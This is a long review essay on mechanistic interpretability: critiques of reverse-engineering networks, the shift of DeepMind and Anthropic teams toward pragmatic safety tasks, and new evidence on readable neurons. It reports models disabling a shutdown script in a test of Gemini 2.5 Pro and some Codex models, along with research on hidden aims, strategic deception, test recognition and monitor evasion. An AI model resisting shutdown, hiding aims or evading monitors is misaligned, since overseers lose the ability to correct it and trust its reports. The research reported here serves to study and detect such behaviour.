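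Training does not guarantee a readable design, but biologists can explain how the heart pumps blood even though nobody designed it. Kästner and Crook therefore want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by coordinating several strategies: breaking a function into smaller functions, assigning each to a part of the system, interfering with the parts, and trying to rebuild the whole from what they have learned.

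Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit spans five early layers and about 50,000 weights. Olah and colleagues grouped the neurons in those layers by what they respond to, then traced the connections from the curve detectors back towards the input. They found that simple edge filters combine into lines, and lines into curves.

A rival explanation was that the neurons responded to a fixed set of curved objects, not to curves in general. The team tested this with artificial images, and the neurons responded to curves whatever their colour or fill. One of the researchers then followed the team's explanation to set the weights of a new network by hand, and the new network responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, meaning that a wrong explanation would probably have failed it.

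This is strong evidence that training can produce a mechanism people can understand and even write themselves, but weaker evidence about large language models, because detecting curves is a simple visual task. A July 2026 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, still describes a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small and explaining planning or deception in the most advanced systems. Kästner and Crook say that how far a network can be divided into components is a matter of degree, and that researchers can find out only by trying.

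### Psychologists and drivers

Hendrycks and Hiscott note that few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron. But psychologists couldn't do this, because they can't record every neuron in a living brain, whereas researchers can in a language model.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, compares the field with biology, as Goodfire does. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", and that biologists haven't given up. This overstates the advantage, because nobody designed the mechanisms that training produced, and a deterministic system can still be too complicated to understand. Kästner and Crook concede that neuroscientists have no comprehensive account of the brain after decades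 of work. Potts treats the sceptics' view as "a call to action", but admits that current approaches to explanation may not deliver.

The essay also points to people's tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up as "we know more than we can tell". A driver who chooses one parking space over the one beside it, for example, often can't say why. Since people struggle to explain their own decisions, Hendrycks and Hiscott find it ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a model's reasoning.

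The driver's difficulty with introspection is a good reason to distrust what a model says about its own reasons, and optimists distrust this too. But a researcher who examines activations doesn't rely on introspection. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary work on why Claude 3.5 Haiku began to get easy two-choice questions wrong when the user announced a harmful purpose. Without having to ask the model for its reasons, researchers found a single refusal feature that steered attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy from 48 to 93 per cent.

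The parking example is still partly right. If hundreds of small influences tipped the driver's choice, even an outside observer with a perfect record of the driver's brain would need a very long explanation. Some of a model's decisions may be like this, since the refusal feature shows only that not all of them are.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that nobody has shown that AI reasoning consists of processes a person could grasp. The field agrees that this is unproven. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists it among the working assumptions of mechanistic interpretability, as do Ayonrinde and Jaburi.

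### Short explanations and edge cases

The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could condense its behaviour into a paragraph, which would take up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less than the weights. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who argued in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to recognise pedestrians, somebody would have solved that problem ages ago.

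This is convincing as an argument against one short explanation of a whole model, but researchers don't need one, just as doctors don't need a one-paragraph account of the human body. They can write many explanations, each for one behaviour, and Kästner and Crook argue that even fairly abstract ones can be useful. Curve detectors are also an exception to Hinton's point, since a researcher wrote that algorithm by hand after seeing how the network did it. However, recognising a pedestrian is much harder than recognising a curve, and a large collection of short explanations could still miss the cause of the next failure.

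Hendrycks and Hiscott think an explanation that compresses a model into its main features would miss the cases that matter most, because much of the model's complexity is there to handle inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who wrote that trying to explain things leads learners to look for general patterns and may cause them to overlook exceptions.

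But some explanations reveal exceptions. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classifies an apple as a phone if somebody sticks a label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook note that ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this. Researchers looked inside the model and found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows this can predict that other labels will fool the model too. Gao and colleagues predicted from their bracket-counting circuit that their own model would fail on long nested lists, and it did.

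In both examples, the exception followed from the main mechanism. Exceptions that have their own rare mechanisms are a more serious worry. Ball quotes Olah, a leading optimist, as saying that most of a network's features may be so rare that researchers can't detect them, like "dark matter". Black-box testing also struggles to detect rare cases. So this premise is a strong objection to using interpretability to certify that a model is safe, but a weaker objection to using it alongside other tests.

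### The record, then and since

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on interpretability "roughly nonexistent". They list five disappointments:

- Feature visualisation, which dates from 2015, generates images that strongly activate a neuron. Many of the images are too strange to interpret, and many neurons are polysemantic.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter for a decision. Some of the maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values, so they can't have shown what it had learned.
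- A neuron in the language model BERT appeared to have a clear meaning in 2021, until researchers tried other texts.
- A 2023 study of the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla took months and produced only a partial explanation of one task.
- Google DeepMind cut back its work on SAEs in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

The first two are mostly of historical interest. They come from research on image classifiers, and critics had questioned saliency maps by 2018. The 2023 paper that Hendrycks co-wrote lists both methods separately from mechanistic interpretability. The BERT and Chinchilla studies are also old, but they illustrate a continuing problem, that an explanation may hold only for the examples on which researchers found it. The result on SAEs was recent and concerned the field's most popular tool. The list leaves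 out circuit tracing, which Anthropic had published two months before the essay.

Potts replied in August 2025 that interpretability had already improved AI systems. In 2013, two researchers used a method for tracing a network's decisions to design a leading image classifier. Later, the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns led to better versions of state space models, an alternative to transformers. These successes made models more capable, but Potts conceded that there was still no success story for safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had found a circuit behind the sycophancy. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the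 near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

The evidence since then is mixed. Nanda said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises safety tests had influenced the work of Google DeepMind's team. That is closer to the kind of case Potts was looking for. Cammarata argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread the early evidence that neurons were hopelessly tangled.

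Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs, probes and even causal experiments can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions. They had run many statistical comparisons without correcting for the number, so some came out positive by chance.

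In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also given up on ambitious reverse engineering. Anthropic's team has since shifted its priorities in a similar direction. So Hendrycks and Hiscott were largely right about the most ambitious version of the programme. But "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh a description of the field's findings, and both teams still study the internals of models.

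### Representation engineering looks inside too

Representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, also examines a network's internals. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, call it "top-down" because it begins with a concept such as honesty and looks for a pattern of activity across many neurons. They describe mechanistic interpretability as working from the bottom up.

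The method has two parts, reading and control, both of which require access to the model's internals. To read a concept such as morality, the researchers show the model many scenarios and have it consider how much of the concept each contains. For a process such as lying, they compare prompts that require it with prompts that do not. They then fit a simple linear model to the activations, much as with a probe, to find a direction for the concept. To control the model, they steer it along that direction or train it to change its activations. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that this has made models more honest and harder to attack.

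Hendrycks and Hiscott's best argument for studying models at a higher level is that a model often keeps most of its behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They infer that single components reveal much less than how those components are organised. Zou and colleagues go further and consider such results incompatible with explaining networks purely in terms of circuits.

Neither conclusion follows easily. Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so removing one leaves in place what the earlier layers wrote, and we should expect some robustness. Surviving damage can also be a clue to how a mechanism works. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice preparing to move. When neuroscientists briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity quickly recovered. When they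 silenced both halves, it did not recover before the movement was due. By comparing the results of these interventions, they learned that the two halves were partly redundant and that each could restore the other.

Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat the level of explanation as a hypothesis. Neurons, features, circuits and large populations of neurons are all candidates, and the right choice may depend on the behaviour. They cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same during training and across models of different sizes, while the components that carry it out change. An explanation of the algorithm would then stay accurate for longer than one based on particular attention heads, which would soon be out of date. Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as a form of mechanistic interpretability, so on their definition part of this dispute is about terminology.

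The remaining dispute is over how much a researcher needs to know. A direction for honesty may let someone monitor or steer a model without knowing how the model computes it or which later parts use it. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that is enough for much safety work. But their objection about edge cases applies here too, since one direction summarizes honesty much more briefly than a circuit would, and it may fail on inputs unlike those used to find it.

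They also suggest that Amodei's "MRI for AI" fits their approach better than his, because an MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. The dead salmon study is a reason for caution about such scans too, since Méloux and colleagues include probing among the methods they warn about.

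## The case for partial understanding aimed at specific safety tasks

Steering a model along an honesty direction takes only a partial understanding of the model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided in 2025 that partial understanding is often enough. In a post explaining why the team had given up on complete reverse-engineering, Nanda and colleagues proposed judging research by whether it helps with problems that matter for safety. They want AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to go well, and they don't think this requires near-complete understanding.

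Nanda and colleagues suspect that a network has readable structure, which accounts for the main factors behind its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability has had successes with the readable structure but has made little progress on the tail. Hendrycks and Hiscott think the danger is in the tail. Nanda and colleagues want to find out how useful it is to understand the readable part, though they say their case doesn't depend on this view of networks being right.

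### Why the DeepMind team changed direction

One reason is that models have become more interesting to study. Newer ones sometimes recognise that they are being tested, exploit flaws in how training scores them, or show hints of scheming. Researchers can also train a model to have a known bad property, then test whether a method can find it.

Meanwhile, progress on reverse engineering disappointed the team. SAEs still reconstruct activations with significant error, which shows no sign of going away. Models compensate for parts that researchers switch off, so the results of these experiments are hard to interpret. Networks trained to be readable cost too much to replace leading models. Newer models also do much of their work through long written reasoning, random sampling and calls to outside tools, which leaves far more to explain than a single pass through the network.

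The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it particularly values work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five years. Nanda and colleagues say they would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because they think long-term progress mostly consists of shorter steps.

Nanda and colleagues choose problems that developers have to solve for AGI to go well and that suit interpretability researchers. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda imagines catching a model that has put a major security hole in important monitoring code. The model might be sabotaging the code or might be confused, and its developers are unlikely to respond properly until someone makes a rigorous case for either explanation. Interpretability researchers have practice at this kind of investigation, whether or not it involves looking at activations. Nanda and colleagues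 admit that much of what they now propose isn't mechanistic interpretability.

### Proxy tasks

The models that worry the team most don't exist yet, so nobody can test a method on them. The team therefore picks a goal for future models, which it calls a North Star, and then a proxy task that researchers can try on today's models and clearly succeed or fail at. A proxy task is good if success at it would make researchers believe they were closer to the goal.

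One possible goal is to uncover hidden aims in future AI systems. In a study that Nanda and colleagues cite, one group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim, and a second group tried to find it without being told what it was. The task has a right answer, and it tests whether people can understand something about a model that isn't stated openly in its output.

It can also mislead, because the second group's dataset included some of the documents used to instil the aim, and these were obviously suspicious. Some of the successful approaches therefore amounted to a sophisticated search for odd documents. If a model picked up a bad aim in ordinary training, its training data might contain no such documents. Nanda and colleagues, who admire the study, say it is highly unclear whether the same approaches would work on a real case.

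Their other example is a lie detector that only catches lies accompanied by an explicit admission in the model's reasoning, such as "I should lie now". It would catch 90 per cent of the lies in a benchmark where 90 out of 100 come with an admission, but it would miss 95 out of 100 lies from a strategically deceptive model that makes such admissions in only 5. Researchers who keep adjusting a detector to raise its benchmark score may end up with one like this. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways in which success at the task could fail to serve the goal, and to replace the task when that happens. This is sensible, but it requires judgement about how future models will behave, which scores on current models can't provide.

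The team still prefers testing on imperfect tasks to using its earlier measures. It spent the first half of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, but learned little about how useful SAEs were until it tried them on practical tasks, where simpler methods often worked better. Nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be, or what reducing it would let people do.

A proxy task can be as small as predicting that a certain change to the prompt will stop a certain behaviour. Nanda and colleagues want such predictions to be about what the model does. If adding a direction derived from prompts about testing to a model's activations changes how often it resorts to blackmail, they count that as better evidence than an SAE feature whose label mentions testing.

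Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, ran tests of this kind on ordinary neurons. They selected neurons in open-weight models by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Developers can use a result like this to decide when neurons are worth using, which they could not do from an argument over whether neurons are readable.

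### Starting with the simplest method

Nanda and colleagues think interpretability researchers, themselves included, are too fond of sophisticated techniques. They recommend that researchers first try prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new techniques only when these fail.

The main example is a test of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would let people shut it down. The model solves maths problems in a computer terminal, requesting them one at a time. Before it has finished them all, a message says that the system will shut down when the model requests the next problem. The model can prevent this by disabling a script. Sometimes it does so even when the instructions say "please let us shut you down", which looks like self-preservation.

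Studying the internals of such a large model is expensive, so the team read its written reasoning. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. The team then added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown takes absolute precedence. The model complied every time, and the team ended the investigation.

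The experiment is good evidence that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. It is weaker evidence that the model had no tendency to protect itself, since a model with a mild tendency might also obey a clearer order. The explanation also doesn't cover every model, because Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification. Nanda and colleagues couldn't look inside those models, so they could only guess that models trained for coding treat the script as a puzzle.

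They no longer believe that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its outputs. But the Gemini investigation went quickly because the model's written reasoning revealed the conflict.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's team now worries that written reasoning will become less revealing. In the team's statement of 3 December 2026, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, people who read only their outputs will miss more, so Anthropic's team is working on monitors that read activations directly.

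Another reason to pursue partial understanding is that Anthropic needs to explain to the public what causes real misbehaviour, such as the cyber exploits by Claude and other systems. Lindsey says investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time, or on what in its situation led to the decision. The team also wants to anticipate how future training will affect a model's alignment.

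These are reasons to want results within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult.

The team is keeping some basic research on how models think and how they generalise, which means applying what they learn in training to new situations. Much of this research describes a model at a higher level than its individual components. Anthropic's examples are its studies of how concepts of emotion work in a language model and of an internal "workspace" that holds thoughts Claude doesn't write down.

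Work in the older style also continued as priorities shifted in 2026. That August, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) took apart a one-layer transformer, hoping eventually to read networks like computer programs. They studied connections that link readable parts of the model but are useless or harmful to its behaviour. If researchers could identify these connections reliably, they might be able to delete them and leave only the circuits that matter.

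Two teams with privileged access to leading models have both decided that partial understanding is the better use of most of their time. They judged that it would yield more under time pressure, and neither claims to have proved full understanding impossible. Nanda and colleagues say they "can't rule out" that ambitious goals would work with more time and investment. The teams' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had decided independently, because the work of Lindsey's team had influenced DeepMind's, and Lindsey gave feedback on a draft of the DeepMind post.

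### Curiosity and planning

The first commenter beneath the DeepMind post objects to how the team chooses its work. The commenter argues that thinking about impact, comparative advantage and ten-year payoffs steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had their theories.

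Nanda and colleagues expected this objection and responded, "We think this might be true!" The team members disagree about how much curiosity-led research to do, but they agree that part of the field should do it. They claim that such research already attracts more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it, so the next person to join the field should probably do something more practical. They also think researchers more often persist too long with a bad idea than abandon a good one too early.

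They therefore let people explore freely for a fixed period, typically two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that could show whether the discovery is real. One project they supervised first compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from, token by token. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at detecting when to. So they had the base model generate the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

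Here the task came after the discovery, so a demand for evidence needn't stop people from exploring. The discovery is small compared with evolution, though, and a two-week limit might well have ended a project that needed years. But the appeal to Newton and Darwin leaves out everyone whose curiosity led nowhere. Nobody has good figures on which mistake is more common in interpretability. Nanda and colleagues admit they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

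Lindsey's approach falls between the two positions. According to the DeepMind post, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The post describes Lindsey's team as unusually successful at exploration and attributes this to good taste and to being among the first to examine each new Claude model, an opportunity most researchers don't have.

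The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* also criticizes the post, raising a concern about what happens to understanding when task results determine which research continues. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort that black-box methods avoid. If both face the same test, the field will keep whichever scores best, even if nobody learns why it works. Tasks like finding a model's hidden aim reduce this problem because they reward discovery, but a black-box method can score best on those too.

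### Tools that may fail on later models

Gao (2025), who led OpenAI's sparse-network study, replied to the DeepMind post four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares using partial tools to fixing software by changing settings until it works again. The fix may hold for a while, but someone who doesn't know why it worked can't tell what will break it. Gao writes that many pragmatic approaches "will definitely break at some point". AGI will probably look very different from current models, so Gao wants knowledge that carries over to it, or at least gives a warning before a safety method fails.

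Gao instead proposes understanding small models thoroughly and working upwards. A fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first and smallest GPT model, would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Nanda and colleagues are wary of starting with models that small, because researchers can end up studying quirks that larger models don't share. Gao concedes that full understanding might not be possible.

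Amodei warned about training a model on its scan results, and a commenter on Gao's essay adds that just choosing models that look good on a monitor may also lead to models that evade it, though more slowly. The commenter hopes that deeper understanding would be harder to evade and would let developers fix the cause of a problem.

Another commenter doubts that the ambitious goal makes sense. To be certain of the answer to even one question about a model, a researcher would have to account for the whole network, because something elsewhere in it could overturn the answer. If ambitious researchers settle for answers that are merely well supported, they too are working with partial understanding. This seems right, and if so, much of the dispute is about how much people need to know about a tool before they trust it on a new model.

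Partial tools can't provide some things that full understanding could. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* gives the example of a guarantee that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs. Nanda doesn't promise such a guarantee, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, called for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe. A portfolio adds more confidence if its methods fail in different cases. Two detectors that each miss 20 per cent of lies together miss 4 per cent if their failures are independent, but 20 per cent if they miss the same lies. A new kind of model could cause several tools to fail at once.

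Nanda and colleagues reply that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models, so tools that work now have a reasonable chance of working then. They point out that if AGI turns out to be very different, much of what mechanistic interpretability researchers have learned won't transfer well either. Gao's sparse models, for example, are also transformers.

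## Whether trained networks divide into parts people can read

Gao trains sparse models because ordinary ones seem too tangled to read, and for several years most of the field agreed. That view has been in dispute since October 2026. Researchers at Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme have published evidence that the neurons of ordinary language models are much easier to read than people had thought. If they are right, researchers can study a network directly, without first training an SAE or a transcoder.

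### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known evidence against treating neurons as the readable parts came from InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve circuit. One of its neurons responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a car feature in the same network that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the feature wherever there was room, and that later neurons would recover it. This was the original example of superposition.

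If a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, reading its neurons one by one is nearly hopeless. The network could combine unrelated concepts in many almost equally good ways, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from finding that cats and cars share a neuron. Researchers would have to separate the concepts first, which in practice meant training a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

Two results from 2023 seemed to confirm this for language models. Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their one-layer transformer on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used language models to explain neurons, and found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable on its most generous measure.

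### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, thinks the field misread the evidence from InceptionV1. The October essay, which Cammarata calls informal and a working hypothesis, attributes that evidence to two ordinary problems: the network's architecture made its later layers overflow, and weak interpretability tools made those layers look even less coherent than they were.

Designers have since changed how they build deep networks so that the later layers learn better. Cammarata made such changes to InceptionV1 and retrained it at the same size and on the same data. By Cammarata's estimate, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret, whereas almost none had been interpretable in the original network.

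Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. This experiment is more telling because it tests a clear prediction of superposition, that a network with too few neurons should start combining unrelated things in the same neuron. The small versions instead had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car. Larger versions had several neurons in its place, each for a specific kind of car.

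The two classic examples also have new explanations. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay. The other example was a car feature that seemed to be stored among dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination to recover the car, and knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

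People can find something in common between almost any two pictures, so a V shape that somebody noticed afterwards is weak evidence that the neuron detects Vs. If it does, a V that belongs to neither a cat nor a car should also activate it, just as artificial curves activated the curve detectors.

Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" as well, and eventually also the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was small, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, followed the least legible neurons through training, and found that they expanded to related patterns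 in the same way.

Some evidence from image models points the other way. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons and were more interpretable in a user study. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet also predates the architectural improvements and so is a poor guide to modern networks.

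### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Even a network without superposition can have neurons that are hard to read. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this can happen, and the simplest is that the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons store two features as (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). The features don't interfere, but each neuron reacts to both. So Cammarata has to show both that the superposition story was wrong and that features line up with neurons.

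One reason to expect trained networks to divide into readable parts is that the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. A model's residual stream can be rotated without changing its behaviour, but its neurons' activations can't, so training may favour putting something meaningful on a single neuron.

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests that superposition occurs only in the residual stream, at least in well-trained models near full capacity. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile. Compression is also much more necessary in the stream. In six layers of the original transformer's size, 12,288 neurons add their outputs to the same 512 numbers, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other.

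Linsefors also points out that VPD, one of Goodfire's methods for dividing a network into components, found fewer active MLP components than there are MLP neurons. If neurons were storing extra features, one would expect more components than neurons.

If Linsefors is right, readable neurons would not make a model easy to trace, because one neuron affects another mostly through the residual stream, where signals still overlap. The useless connections that Turner and colleagues studied in their one-layer transformer are an example.

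### What counts as one job

Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with open weights. Roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

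A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, but in many newer models it can be. A neuron in these models takes two weighted sums of the stream, passes the first through a smoother function similar to the ReLU to get a gate, and multiplies the gate by the second sum. If the gate is 2 and the second sum is −3, the activation is −6, and the neuron subtracts six times its output vector from the stream. A neuron can therefore do one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. If each pole is counted separately, a neuron with an unrelated job at each pole looks like two clean units.

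The figure also depends on how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it. One neuron in Cammarata's examples responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the era. An auditor who considers only strong activations would record one job. An auditor who includes the weak ones might record three, or might decide that they all concern the age of steamships and record one. Auditors also have to decide whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one job or two.

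The tools also introduce errors. Cammarata's auditing tool attributed "unrelated jobs" to the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text. In fact, the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" would come next.

When Cammarata looked more closely at small samples, considering only strong activations, about 97 per cent of cases were not an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, but kept one in the essay because early reviewers "felt unanchored without even a rough number".

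The 2023 and 2026 studies used different models, tools and definitions, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent doesn't measure progress. But the choice of threshold doesn't explain the whole difference. Even a strict auditor who splits the Titanic neuron's activations into three jobs can see how the jobs are related, whereas the rater in 2023 usually couldn't form any hypothesis. This is why Cammarata cares more about why things share a neuron than about how many do.

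### Three tests on one model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, describes three ways neurons could have turned out to be unreadable. Only groups of neurons might have played identifiable roles. Each neuron might have reached extreme values on inputs too varied for any short description. Or people might have been able to describe neurons, but too vaguely to predict when and how strongly they fire.

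The team, which included Cammarata, tested these possibilities on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer in this kind of model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

In the first test, the researchers kept only the strongest neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This left 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for every token, a cut of 92.2 per cent. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 per cent. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the model would typically give the correct token about 6 per cent less probability.

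A model can lose much of its ability while its average loss rises only slightly. Suppose it needs some skill on only one token in 10,000, and without that skill its loss on those tokens rises from 2 to 10. Its average loss rises by 8 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0008, or 0.04 per cent. The model could lose dozens of such skills before its average loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the residual stream at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a model predict only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He added that papers had made the damage look small by reporting it on a linear scale. Tigges and colleagues say that removing weak activations had only modest effects on the model's capabilities, but the skills that matter for safety may be among the rare ones.

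The test also left out each layer's shared expert, which processes every token whatever the router chooses. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that including the shared expert raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under Goodfire's rule from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share to 12 per cent for the same rise in loss, which is still sparse, though less so than the headline figure.

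In the second test, Tigges and colleagues examined how many different things a neuron does. They traced which earlier neurons drive its activations and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the model uses the neuron in the same way on both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that was overwhelmingly more important than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare "Tornado" mode.

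This is a better way to define a job than asking whether the texts look alike to a person, but somebody still has to set a threshold for how similar two patterns must be to count as one mode. A mode that is unimportant on average may also be decisive on the few inputs where it appears.

For the third test, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each in plain language. A second model then used the descriptions in three ways:

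- It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, with 95 per cent accuracy against random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. This recovered 73 per cent of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that anyone could have restored.
- It wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

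Random text is an easy test of a neuron's description. If a neuron responds to the Titanic, random passages will rarely mention any ship, so the description "ships" might do about as well as "the Titanic". A harder test would use passages about other ocean liners.

Accuracy of 95 per cent also means less for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and a judge using its description is right 95 per cent of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, but would also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 where it doesn't. The neuron would fire in fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged passages.

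The 73 per cent is a share of a ceiling, so if switching a neuron off did 10 units of damage and the ceiling were 8, the simulation would undo about 5.8. The researchers replaced neurons one at a time, and errors that are harmless in one neuron could add up across thousands replaced at once.

All three tests favour strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or, on the negative side, below the 3rd. Encouragingly, the neurons' descriptions are also most precise in these ranges. The team also compared neurons with random directions, the kind of test against explicit alternatives that Méloux and colleagues recommend. Still, Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

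Goodfire's result is also more believable because others had reached a similar one ten months earlier. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features, and used neurons to trace circuits.

### Looking at what a neuron adds

Most research on neurons studies what makes them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead studied what each neuron contributes to the output, because an MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, however varied the inputs that activate it. They read these vectors with the J-lens, a method that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is poised to put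 into words.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher who saw only these two texts, and not the neuron's effect on the output, would have good reason to call it polysemantic. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

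Shone and Dunlap used this approach to revisit three objections to studying neurons:

1. Neurons fire on unrelated inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.
2. The way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
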